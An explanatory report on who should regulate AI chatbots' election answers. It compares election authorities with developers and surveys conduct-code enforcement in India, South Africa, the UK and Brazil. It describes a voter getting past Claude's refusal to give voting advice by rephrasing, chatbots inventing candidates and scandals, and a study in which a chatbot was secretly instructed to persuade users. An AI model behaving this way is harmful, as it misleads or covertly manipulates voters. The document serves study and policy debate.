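# Should election authorities rather than AI companies set the rules for AI models during election campaigns?

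## Who runs elections, and who decides what a chatbot says

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are consumer products that let people question an AI model in ordinary language. Voters use them to find out who is standing in an election, how to cast a ballot and, in some cases, whom to choose. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reported that before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026, one voter in seven was open to deciding with a chatbot's help, and nearly 5 percent had already done so. Two institutions could plausibly set the rules for chatbots' answers: the election authority, which is the public body that runs or supervises a country's elections, and the developer, which is the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves. In most countries the developer decides, but in March 2026 Brazil's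 electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) reports that Mia Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, photographed her Los Angeles County ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined. But when Taylor asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and, for mayor, recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member. ChatGPT similarly resisted naming the most libertarian candidate in a primary until a Georgia voter told it to go by the candidates' voting history.

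A public office had issued the ballot in Taylor's photograph, and election law governed nearly everything on it. But it was up to Anthropic how Claude would handle her two requests.

### Election authorities and their powers

*Electoral Management Design* (2014), a handbook from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on democracy, surveyed 217 countries and territories. It found that elections are run by an institution outside the executive branch in 63 percent of them, by the government itself in 23 percent and by a mixture of the two in 12 percent. The rest hold no national elections.

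In some countries, an institution outside the executive runs elections. It is often an independent commission, as in India, Canada and South Africa. It manages its own budget, its members have security of tenure, and it normally answers to the legislature, the courts or the head of state. In other countries, including Denmark, Singapore and the United States, the government runs elections through a department such as the interior ministry, through local councils, or through both, and any national officials in charge answer to a cabinet minister. In mixed systems, such as those of France, Japan and Spain, a government department conducts the election and an independent body oversees it to some degree.

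Electoral courts are also separate from the executive, so International IDEA counts them with the commissions, but they hold powers that many commissions lack. Joseph (2021), in *Independence in Electoral Management*, traces them to Latin America, where governments had a history of undermining elections and some countries responded by handing the whole process to judges. In Brazil, national and state electoral courts manage the vote and decide the resulting disputes with full judicial power. Such courts can also write binding regulations. This makes them unusually well placed to make a rule for chatbots and enforce it quickly, but it also gives one institution a good deal of power, because the same court writes the rule, applies it and hears the complaints.

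Joseph points out that an election authority can be independent in law but not in practice. A commission that relies on the government for its budget, priorities or staff may yield to government pressure even if the constitution guarantees its independence. *Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, a comparative study, found that autonomous authorities exist largely in democracies, and that greater autonomy and capacity go together with less electoral violence and fewer concerns about legitimacy. This is a correlation, and healthy democracies may produce both stronger authorities and better elections. Because authorities differ so much, letting them decide would put a bench of judges in charge in one country and a department whose minister is up for re-election in another.

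The powers of these bodies vary as much as their form. Their core work is to settle who may take part, accept nominations, conduct the poll, and count and tabulate the votes. Many have other duties too. The authorities of India, Mexico, South Africa and Thailand register political parties. Those of India and France check that campaigns keep to spending limits, whereas in Spain and the United States a separate body supervises party money. The US body, the Federal Election Commission, enforces campaign finance law but does not run any voting, so International IDEA does not class it as an electoral management body.

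Election authorities' powers over what anyone says in a campaign are less consistent. Bosnia and Herzegovina forbids campaign material that shows women or men in a stereotypical, offensive or humiliating way. The authorities of Albania, Peru and Singapore can enforce bans on publishing opinion polls shortly before voting day, though courts in Canada and India have cut back similar powers. Some authorities hold parties to a campaign code of conduct, which may be legally binding or rest on the parties' agreement. The media themselves or a media council more commonly regulate election news.

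Many election authorities, including the United Kingdom's, have no power over content. The UK's Electoral Commission regulates political finance and oversees elections, which local councils run. It also enforces the rules on the "imprint", which UK government guidance describes as the details that certain campaign material must carry to show who published it. "We don't have a remit on deepfakes or the content of campaign material," its spokesperson told Byline Times (2023). In a pre-election statement carried by Ekklesia, the Commission could only urge campaigners to be open about their use of generative AI and to consider whether their material might mislead.

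The Electoral Reform Society's *What does the Electoral Commission do?* (2019) points out that no body in Britain regulates the truthfulness of claims in political adverts, and that the law contains only a narrow ban on knowingly false statements. The advertising regulator, the ASA, exempts political adverts from the rules against misleading advertising. In April 2026 the Electoral Commission began a pilot that searches the internet for deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) that could mislead voters. A human analyst reviews each find. The Commission may then refer it to the police or ask a platform to take it down, but removes nothing itself. It would need new powers from parliament before it could give a chatbot's developer any orders.

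Britain's situation is common. In *Elections in the Age of Information Laws*, a study for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, a nonprofit that assists election authorities, Leaver (2026) found that few of these authorities have an explicit mandate to regulate speech. Some have inferred one from their general duty to deliver free and fair elections, and on that basis they issue regulations or work with online platforms to remove content. Leaver considers this ambiguity itself a risk, because an authority with poorly defined responsibilities may come under pressure to act beyond its traditional role. An authority that claimed power over chatbots on the same basis would be relying on a disputed mandate.

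### Where a chatbot's answer takes shape

A developer's power over what a chatbot says about elections is harder to see than a regulator's, because the developer exercises it at several points between the question and the reply.

Training is the deepest of these. A model learns from a very large body of text, and the developer then trains it further by rewarding the kinds of reply it wants more of. Anthropic states in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it wants people asking about politics to get accurate, balanced responses and reach their own conclusions. It therefore trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, partly by rewarding responses that reflect a chosen set of values. The developer controls this stage. Because one trained model may serve users in many countries, a habit it picks up in training can appear during elections in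 all of them.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Because it is text, a company can rewrite it in an afternoon. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic revised Claude's system prompt to include political guidelines, under which Claude should offer no unsolicited political opinions, avoid persuasive rhetoric and use neutral terms. Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", that is, to state an opposing view well enough that its supporters would recognise it.

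An AI company writes the system prompt for its own chatbot. But AI companies also sell access to their models, and a newspaper, bank or political party that builds a product on one can usually write its own system prompt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that every instruction has a level of authority and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI first, then the customers who build on its models (whom OpenAI calls "developers"), then the person typing. Many of OpenAI's guidelines are defaults that customers can override. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec instructs the model to obey users and customers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer kind of answer (OpenAI, 2025).

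The same model can give different election answers in different products, and a rule about "what ChatGPT may say" would not automatically cover another firm's product built on the same model. Users also have some control over the answers. Taylor, who had no access to Claude's training or system prompt, got past its refusal by asking a better question.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks the question before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. It can block either one or substitute a stock reply. Filters may stop harmless questions along with the ones they are meant to catch, but a developer can quickly switch one on for a single country during a single campaign without retraining the model. Customers can also add their own filters.

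Many chatbots also search the web and compose answers from the pages they find, so more parties share control over what they say. The developer decides when the model searches and can favour certain sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that, for the American midterm elections of November 2026, ChatGPT drew on data about registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local election officials. Election authorities can therefore influence a chatbot's answers by supplying facts, without regulating anyone. Argentina's electoral chamber went further in 2023. Leaver recounts that, with support from Meta, it offered voters its own WhatsApp chatbot, which supplied electoral information from a menu.

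Campaigns have also noticed that chatbots' answers depend on what they find online. The political scientist Yamil Velez told the reporters on the American story that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. Strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots seem to prefer, such as bullet points. Even a model trained to treat opposing sides with equal depth and willingness could therefore give voters a lopsided answer if one candidate had published far more well-formatted pages than the other.

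Finally, developers set usage rules for their customers, such as a ban on using a model to impersonate a candidate. These rules are part of a developer's election policy, but they apply to people, and the model may never be shown them. Developers enforce them mainly by watching for misuse and closing accounts.

All of these controls depend on the developer or a contracted customer operating the computers that run the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. Whoever runs it can then write a new system prompt, leave out the filters and train it further, and the original developer has no practical way to stop them.

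### Rules on campaigners and rules on models

Public debate about AI in elections often conflates two things that work differently. One is the set of rules for people who use AI to campaign, such as imprint requirements, bans on deepfakes of candidates and duties to label synthetic material. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has proposed that campaigners put a clear transparency marker on any material that manipulates a political figure's voice or image. Even these rules are still limited in many places. According to a text in an election-law database hosted by Mexico's Electoral Tribunal, most countries regulate online campaigning less than they regulate traditional media and traditional campaigning.

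Other rules would govern what the model itself may say to a voter. Taylor's conversation with Claude shows why rules on campaigners do not cover this. Under an imprint law, there would have been no one to name, because no candidate had paid for the answer and nobody had published it. A deepfake ban would not have applied, because nothing in the answer was forged. A monitoring system like the British pilot, which scans online content, would not have found a private exchange. To learn how Claude treats such requests, a regulator would have to put the questions to it many times, in many wordings, and record the answers.

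Some cases are borderline. AI companies and researchers already envisage campaigns having their own chatbots, which voters could question directly. Such a chatbot would be both campaign material and an AI model. Advertising in chatbots is also borderline. Erikson notes that OpenAI has been testing adverts in ChatGPT. If a candidate's campaign paid for a place in an answer, the old question of who paid for the message would return, and existing disclosure law might well apply. But when a chatbot recommends a candidate and no one has paid for the recommendation, the rule has to apply to the model and, through it, to the company.

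Election authorities and developers have rival claims over this model behaviour. A rule on it could be a prohibition, or it could require accurate information about how to vote, even-handed treatment of parties, or regular audits, which are structured tests of a model's answers. Brazil's ban on voting advice is about as strict as such a rule can be. Erikson would rather let voters keep the advice, require developers to adopt internal policies on it, and have independent auditors examine both the policies and the answers.

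Whoever writes the rules has to meet four tests. The first is legitimacy, meaning a mandate that voters and competing parties accept, including those that lose. The second is technical capacity, the ability to turn a principle such as even-handedness into instructions that a model will follow, and to detect when it does not. The third is reach, or whether the rules bind the chatbots that a country's voters use, including those from foreign companies and those that run on open-weight models. The fourth is resistance to abuse, or how likely the rules are to stay fair when an incumbent or the owner of an AI company wants to turn them against opponents.

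## What chatbots do to voters' knowledge and choices

In the week before the United Kingdom's elections of 7 May 2026, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,005 adults online for Demos, a think tank. According to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*, the firm weighted the sample to represent the population. One in five respondents had used a chatbot or an AI search service to look for information about the local and devolved elections. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* puts this at more than 10 million people. The one-in-five share is about four times the share of voters who, in Erikson's figures, had already let a chatbot help them decide. The two polls asked different questions, but together they suggest that most people who consult a chatbot about an election want facts, not a recommendation.

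Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for information vary with the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a February survey of 5,119 adults that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information, but only 13 percent use them to get news. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63 percent were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms. Caucus AI, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, expected 15 percent of voters to seek information from chatbots before voting. These voters were disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian, and they trusted the answers more than other voters.

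Asking chatbots about elections looks much rarer in records of actual conversations than in polls. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or some 25 conversations, were requests for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible with the polls because they measure the share of conversations rather than the share of people. Someone who talks to Claude 200 times a year and asks about the election once would be counted in a poll as a person who asks, but that question would make up only half a percent of their conversations.

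Political use also rises when there is an election. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by Free Systems, found that politics' share of conversations rose by about 20 percent in states that held primaries in May. Only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

### Wrong dates and invented candidates

On 27 March 2026, six weeks before the Scottish Parliament election, Demos put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each of five services: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews in Google's search results, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, and the companion chatbot Replika. Of the answers, 34.1 percent contained factual errors. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* classes 55.6 percent of answers as entirely accurate, 25.3 percent as partly accurate but with errors, and 8.75 percent as entirely inaccurate. Replika did worst, with errors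 in 56.4 percent of its answers, followed by ChatGPT at 46.2 percent.

Some of the errors could have stopped people from voting, such as a wrong date for election day or wrong information about whether voters needed to bring ID. Others could have hurt a candidate. One answer included a candidate who did not exist, and two others included made-up scandals, one about expenses and one about nepotism.

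The test was limited to one day and three constituencies, and questions about local candidates are harder than questions about party leaders, because less has been written about the candidates. The average also weights Replika and ChatGPT equally, although ChatGPT has far more users. But ChatGPT's error rate was well above the average, so weighting the services by use might well raise the overall error rate.

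An American test had similar results to the Scottish one. Forum AI, which examines chatbots' answers on news topics, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other subjects. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported a 90 percent failure rate on elections, but that figure includes answers it judged biased or poorly sourced, and those judgements are much easier to dispute than factual errors.

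Chatbots seem to be getting better at explaining how to vote. States United Democracy Center (2026), an American organisation that works on election rules, examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found them better than before, but fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* found that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes of earlier models, but give a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

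Errors about facts such as the election date, the list of candidates or the ID voters must bring are the easiest for a rule to address, because the election authority already has the right answers. No authority has an official answer on whether a party's housing policy would work.

### Chatbots designed to inform

A chatbot can explain things that a leaflet or a questionnaire cannot. Many European voters use voting advice applications, which ask for their views on about 30 policy statements and show which party agrees with them most. In *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, says that people who do not understand a statement in Germany's version, the Wahl-O-Mat, end up clicking at random. They can ask a chatbot what the terms mean. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy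 using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Feeling informed is weaker evidence of learning than answering more questions correctly, but written election material often fails to reach these voters.

The more careful projects restrict what the chatbot can draw on. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and other researchers launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions about the parties from their manifestos. If a manifesto doesn't address a point, the chatbot tells the user so. It attributes each claim to the party instead of presenting it as fact, and users can have a claim checked against the internet. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped to develop a stricter Dutch chatbot, for which researchers wrote all the answers in advance. This prevents it from inventing anything, but it can answer only the questions its makers foresaw.

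Neither tool recommends a party, and Zhu thinks voters should ask chatbots about the parties but not which one to choose. General-purpose chatbots can recommend a party unless their developers prevent it.

### Advice that favours a few parties

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the AP, tested how chatbots advise voters. It gave the policy preferences of fictitious voters to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral, and asked which parties suited those voters. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the AP used 1,500 such profiles and requested three choices for each. The AP used StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting advice applications, for comparison.

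When chatbots gave Dutch voting advice, their first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. For one chatbot the share was over 80 percent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. Several parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, hardly ever appeared, and University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that this was true even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly.

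Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side of politics had "sucked up all the votes in that corner". One proposed explanation is that a language model produces likely continuations, and a large, much-discussed party is a safe guess for anyone on its side. The model may also fail to distinguish between parties with similar programmes. But prominence cannot fully explain the results, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

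Danish researchers found a different pattern when they asked several models to recommend parties to fictitious voters. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues ran the test in February and March 2026, building the voters from real candidates' answers to a Danish voting questionnaire. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models disproportionately picked the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

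When Brandl's team had the models answer the policy questions themselves, the answers placed all of them in the centre or to the left of it. So a model's own apparent leaning does not reliably predict which parties it will recommend, and a developer could correct one without correcting the other. The team gave the models no background information, so they relied on what they had learned in training. Many consumer chatbots search the web, so voters may have received somewhat different advice.

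Small parties do worst in chatbots' recommendations when little has been written about them. The AP ran a second test before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, where parties that exist in only one town often do well. It warned, according to NL Times, that chatbots ignore local parties. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, an account of the study by the email provider Beeble, reports that under 1 percent of recommendations named a local party.

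Specialised AI tools were no better. The website keus.nl offered AI-generated voting advice for the same elections, and local media reported that such tools listed parties that did not exist and asked about matters outside the council's powers. The creator of keus.nl took the site offline. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) acknowledged in an internal briefing, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), that it had no instruments to ban or regulate such tools. The ministry had started talks with the large chatbot providers after the AP's first test.

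Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, as they refuse to help people make improvised weapons. The AP could recommend this but not order it. It ran the tests as the Dutch coordinating supervisor for AI and algorithms, so the best evidence on the problem came from a body that was neither an election authority nor an AI developer.

### How far a conversation can move opinion

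Nobody had told the chatbots in these tests to favour anyone, but other studies have measured what happens when someone does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest of these. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and they compared the result with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

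Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Telling models to supply information and evidence made more difference. Models given this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Extra training also helped. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points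 to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers.

Chatbots were less accurate when they were set up to be more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 percent of them accurate. When they told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the set-ups designed for maximum persuasion, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

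The evidence suggests that lying was not what made the models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore protect voters from falsehoods, but it would not stop a chatbot from swaying them with a one-sided selection of true statements. Preventing that would require a rule on even-handedness, which is much harder to write.

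Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments on persuading voters in *Nature* the same month, and Velez and colleagues cite them as evidence that chatbots instructed to persuade can change political attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a change of attitude is an unreliable guide to what people will do. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than voting.

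### From paid conversations to real elections

All these experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, a weakness that Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Outside a study, most people may not make time for such conversations.

Velez and colleagues tried to get around this by building a chatbot service and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people at random. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, an unconditional regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally, while the rest used an unmodified chatbot. Some of the latter then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

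Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open conversation shifted 21 percent of people. The covert campaign shifted about 1 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added prompts to the service to encourage talk about the economy. The passing mentions were also weak, since people who saw more than twice as many were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

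These results make a secret persuasion campaign by a developer look less frightening than the survey experiments do. They also suggest how to catch one. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, where outside auditors can find it. But basic income was not on the ballot, and the team changed only the system prompt, whereas a developer could also train a model to persuade. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid.

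Voting advice differs because the voter raises the subject and wants an answer. Neither the covert nor the open arm of the experiment reproduces that, and the Dutch and Danish tests recorded what chatbots recommended to invented voters, not what real voters did next. As a rough calculation, suppose that 5 percent of voters ask a chatbot whom to choose, and that its answer leads one in twenty of them to switch from one leading party to the other. That would move 0.25 percent of all voters and change the margin between the two parties by half a percentage point. Most elections are not that close. But a widely used chatbot can make the same mistake for everyone who asks, while friends and relatives who give bad advice tend to err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel out.

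## How election authorities enforce conduct codes on parties and broadcasters

False and one-sided campaign talk was a problem long before chatbots could produce it. Many countries deal with it through a conduct code, a set of rules on how parties, candidates or broadcasters must behave during a campaign. India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Brazil enforce such rules in very different ways. In South Africa and the United Kingdom, a body other than the election authority polices broadcasters.

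### India: a code that rests on consent

India's Model Code of Conduct is not a law. The parties agreed to be bound by it, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Model Code of Conduct for the Guidance of Political Parties and Candidates*. Kerala introduced a code for its state election in February 1960, and several other states took up the idea in 1968 and 1969, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Manual on Model Code of Conduct* (2019). The Election Commission enforces the code under Article 324 of the constitution, which puts the Commission in charge of elections. The code takes effect on the day the Commission announces the election dates.

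The Election Commission of India's *Compendium of Instructions On Model Code of Conduct* (2024) contains the full text of the code, which covers both what campaigners say and what governments do. Parties may criticise their rivals' policies and record but not their private lives. They must avoid unverified allegations and may not appeal to caste or religious loyalties. A chapter on the party in power bars its ministers from campaigning on official visits, advertising their achievements at public expense or, once the Commission has announced the election, promising new roads or drinking water. Bribing or intimidating voters is also a crime, so the Commission can involve the police, but it has only its own authority to enforce most of the other rules.

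Anyone can complain through a phone app, a website or a call centre. By 14 May 2024, two months into that year's general election campaign, the public had sent in 422,432 complaints, according to the Election Commission of India's *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024). The Commission reported acting on 99.9 percent of them and resolving 88.7 percent in an average of less than 100 minutes. It can do this because it has many staff in the field. For the state elections of spring 2026, it deployed more than 5,000 mobile squads, according to NewKerala's *ECI Deploys 5,000+ Squads, Enforces Strict Code for 2026 State Polls* (2026).

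Complaints about speeches take longer. On 5 April 2024 K. Chandrashekar Rao, a former chief minister of Telangana, attacked the Congress party at a press conference, and a Congress official complained the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *EC Bans KCR From Campaigning for 48 Hours* reports that the Commission found a breach and barred Rao from campaigning for two days, starting on the evening of 1 May. The ban began 25 days after the complaint and 12 days before Telangana voted.

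The Election Commission of India usually starts with a notice asking the politician for an explanation. It may then issue a censure, a published reprimand. In a 2024 order, the Commission "strongly censures" a Congress official, Supriya Shrinate, and warns her to be careful in public, but imposes nothing else. The next step is a campaign ban. West Bengal's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, was banned from campaigning for 24 hours in 2021, according to ThePrint. Scroll.in's *Model code violations* reports bans of 48 hours for a Union minister and 72 hours for an opposition leader in 2019, and The Hindu's *MCC violation* describes a seven-day ban on a state legislator who had threatened people who voted for the BJP, the national governing party.

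On paper, the maximum penalty is heavier, because a separate order on party symbols lets the Commission suspend or withdraw the official recognition of a party that defies the code. But the Commission cannot fine anyone for a breach, and only the courts can unseat a winner for breaches that are also offences under election law.

The Commission has much more control over public servants. During the 2024 campaign it removed the police chief of Andhra Pradesh and the head of that state's liquor corporation. It can also extend its rules without going to parliament. In November 2026 it applied the curbs on serving officials to retired officials on state contracts, after complaints that they had been calling election staff to meetings. The Hitavada's *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026) reports that the Commission did this in a letter to five states.

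Officials check television advertisements before broadcast. Under a Supreme Court order of April 2004, included in the compendium, a party must submit each advertisement to a certifying committee at least three days before it airs. Parties can challenge the committee's decision. When the Aam Aadmi Party complained in 2024 about the handling of a campaign song, the Commission told Delhi's chief electoral officer to re-examine the song and clear it.

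### South Africa: a statute and a court

South Africa put its code into law. LawLibrary's *Electoral Act, 1998* (1998) requires every party to sign the code before contesting an election and every candidate to sign before joining a list. Parties and candidates may not use language that could provoke violence, publish false or defamatory allegations about opponents, or abuse a position of power to influence the result. A separate section forbids anyone to publish false information with the intention of influencing an election. The wording is broad enough to cover a technology company, but a developer whose model gets a fact wrong normally has no such intention.

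The Electoral Commission may try to settle a complaint by conciliation, and its chief electoral officer can take the matter to court. The Electoral Court makes the final decision on breaches. It can issue a warning, impose a fine of up to 200,000 rand, or ban a party from public media, meetings and advertising. It can also reduce a party's votes, disqualify a candidate or cancel a party's registration. A criminal conviction for breaching the code can lead to up to ten years in prison. These powers go far beyond the Indian Commission's. The Act's enforcement provisions do not set a deadline for a ruling.

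In March 2014, before South Africa's general election, the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, sent a text message to more than 1.5 million voters saying that an official report showed how President Jacob Zuma "stole your money" to build a private home. The governing African National Congress went to court, arguing that the report had found no theft. A High Court judge rejected the complaint, the Electoral Court upheld it and ordered a retraction, and the Constitutional Court then reversed the Electoral Court in *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress*. The leading judgment treated the message as an opinion about the report, and held that the ban on false statements did not cover opinions. The ruling came in January 2015, eight months after the vote.

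Three courts examined one sentence and disagreed about whether it was a false statement of fact. Chatbots routinely write similar sentences in private conversations, so a rule against false statements would be hard to apply to a model's summary of a scandal.

Broadcasters answer to another body, the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa. The Electronic Communications Act of 2005 requires stations that cover an election to treat all parties equitably and give conflicting views a reasonable hearing. The authority's complaints committee hears disputes, and the authority can penalise the stations it licenses. South Africa's election authority therefore polices parties but not airtime, even though it is backed by a specialised court.

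### United Kingdom: money for one regulator, airtime for another

Britain has no binding code on what parties may say, but its Electoral Commission can fine parties and campaigners for breaking the rules on spending, donations and imprints. The maximum fine is £20,000, and Full Fact notes that the government's elections strategy of July 2025 proposed raising it to £500,000. Investigations can take years. In July 2018 the Commission fined Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union, a total of £61,000 for several offences, including overspending in the referendum of June 2016.

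Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces election rules on television and radio. The rules apply to every service it licenses and to the BBC's UK services, according to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2017), but most broadcasters have no duty to cover an election. Any that do cover one must follow *Section six* (2024) of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, on elections and referendums. Candidates may not present programmes during the campaign. If one candidate takes part in an item about a constituency, the broadcaster must offer the same chance to rivals whose parties have significant support there, and any report on the constituency must list everyone who is standing. Discussion of election issues must stop when the polls open.

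The central rule requires broadcasters to give parties "due weight", taking account of past results and current support, rather than equal time. Ofcom once kept a list of "larger parties" with a stronger claim to coverage, but *Ofcom's new rules on elections and referendums* (Goldberg, 2017) records its decision to drop the concept. Editors now have to weigh the evidence of support themselves and defend their judgement if someone complains. Anyone who wants a chatbot to be even-handed also has to decide how much weight to give each party, especially small ones, and Ofcom has at least had to work out an answer.

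Anyone can complain to Ofcom, and a special committee deals with urgent cases during an election. On 28 November 2019 Channel 4 held a party leaders' debate on climate change. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not attend, and the channel put a melting ice sculpture in his place. The Conservative Party complained that this was partisan. Ofcom's committee considered the programme as a whole and rejected the complaint on 3 December, five days after the broadcast and nine days before the vote. It could decide so quickly partly because nobody disputed what Channel 4 had shown.

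Ofcom can fine a commercial broadcaster £250,000 or 5 percent of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and can revoke its licence. Before the 2024 general election, it warned broadcasters that the highest level of due impartiality applied and that it would probably treat breaches as serious, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Election Programming*. Broadcasters therefore do much of the enforcement themselves. Channel 4's *Election Guidelines* instruct programme-makers to consult the legal and compliance department before including a candidate in any item.

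### Brazil: allotted airtime and the right of reply

Brazil's electoral courts oversee both parties and broadcasters. The Elections Law of 1997 bars parties from buying advertising on radio or television and instead requires stations to carry free election broadcasts in the last weeks of the campaign. The law divides 90 percent of this airtime according to parties' seats in the lower house of Congress and the other 10 percent equally among qualifying parties.

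The same law gives a right of reply to any candidate, party or coalition that a broadcast or publication has defamed, insulted or knowingly misrepresented. A candidate attacked in an opponent's free election broadcast has 24 hours to request a reply, or 48 hours if the attack came in a station's ordinary programming. The accused then has 24 hours to respond, and the court must rule within 72 hours of the request. If the complaint succeeds, the reply runs in the same medium. In free election broadcasts, it lasts at least as long as the attack and never less than a minute.

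In October 2022, between the two rounds of Brazil's presidential election, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) ordered the Jovem Pan network to broadcast replies from Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whom its commentators had attacked. It also set a fine of 25,000 reais for repeating the statements. The network called this censorship. The order shows how far a fast court can go while voters are still deciding, and why its critics worry about that power.

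Stations that ignore the rules risk fines, and the court can take their normal programming off the air for 24 hours, doubling the period for each repeat offence. Candidates risk heavier penalties. In June 2023 the TSE barred Jair Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030 for abuse of power and misuse of the media. In July 2022, while president, he had attacked the voting system in a meeting with foreign ambassadors that state television broadcast. Even this court took almost a year to impose its heaviest penalty, and Bolsonaro had already lost the election by then.

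### Do the codes change behaviour?

The effect of a conduct code is hard to measure because the code applies to every party in the country at once, leaving no comparison group. The available evidence is mostly enforcement records, which the authorities compile themselves, and complaints from parties that feel mistreated.

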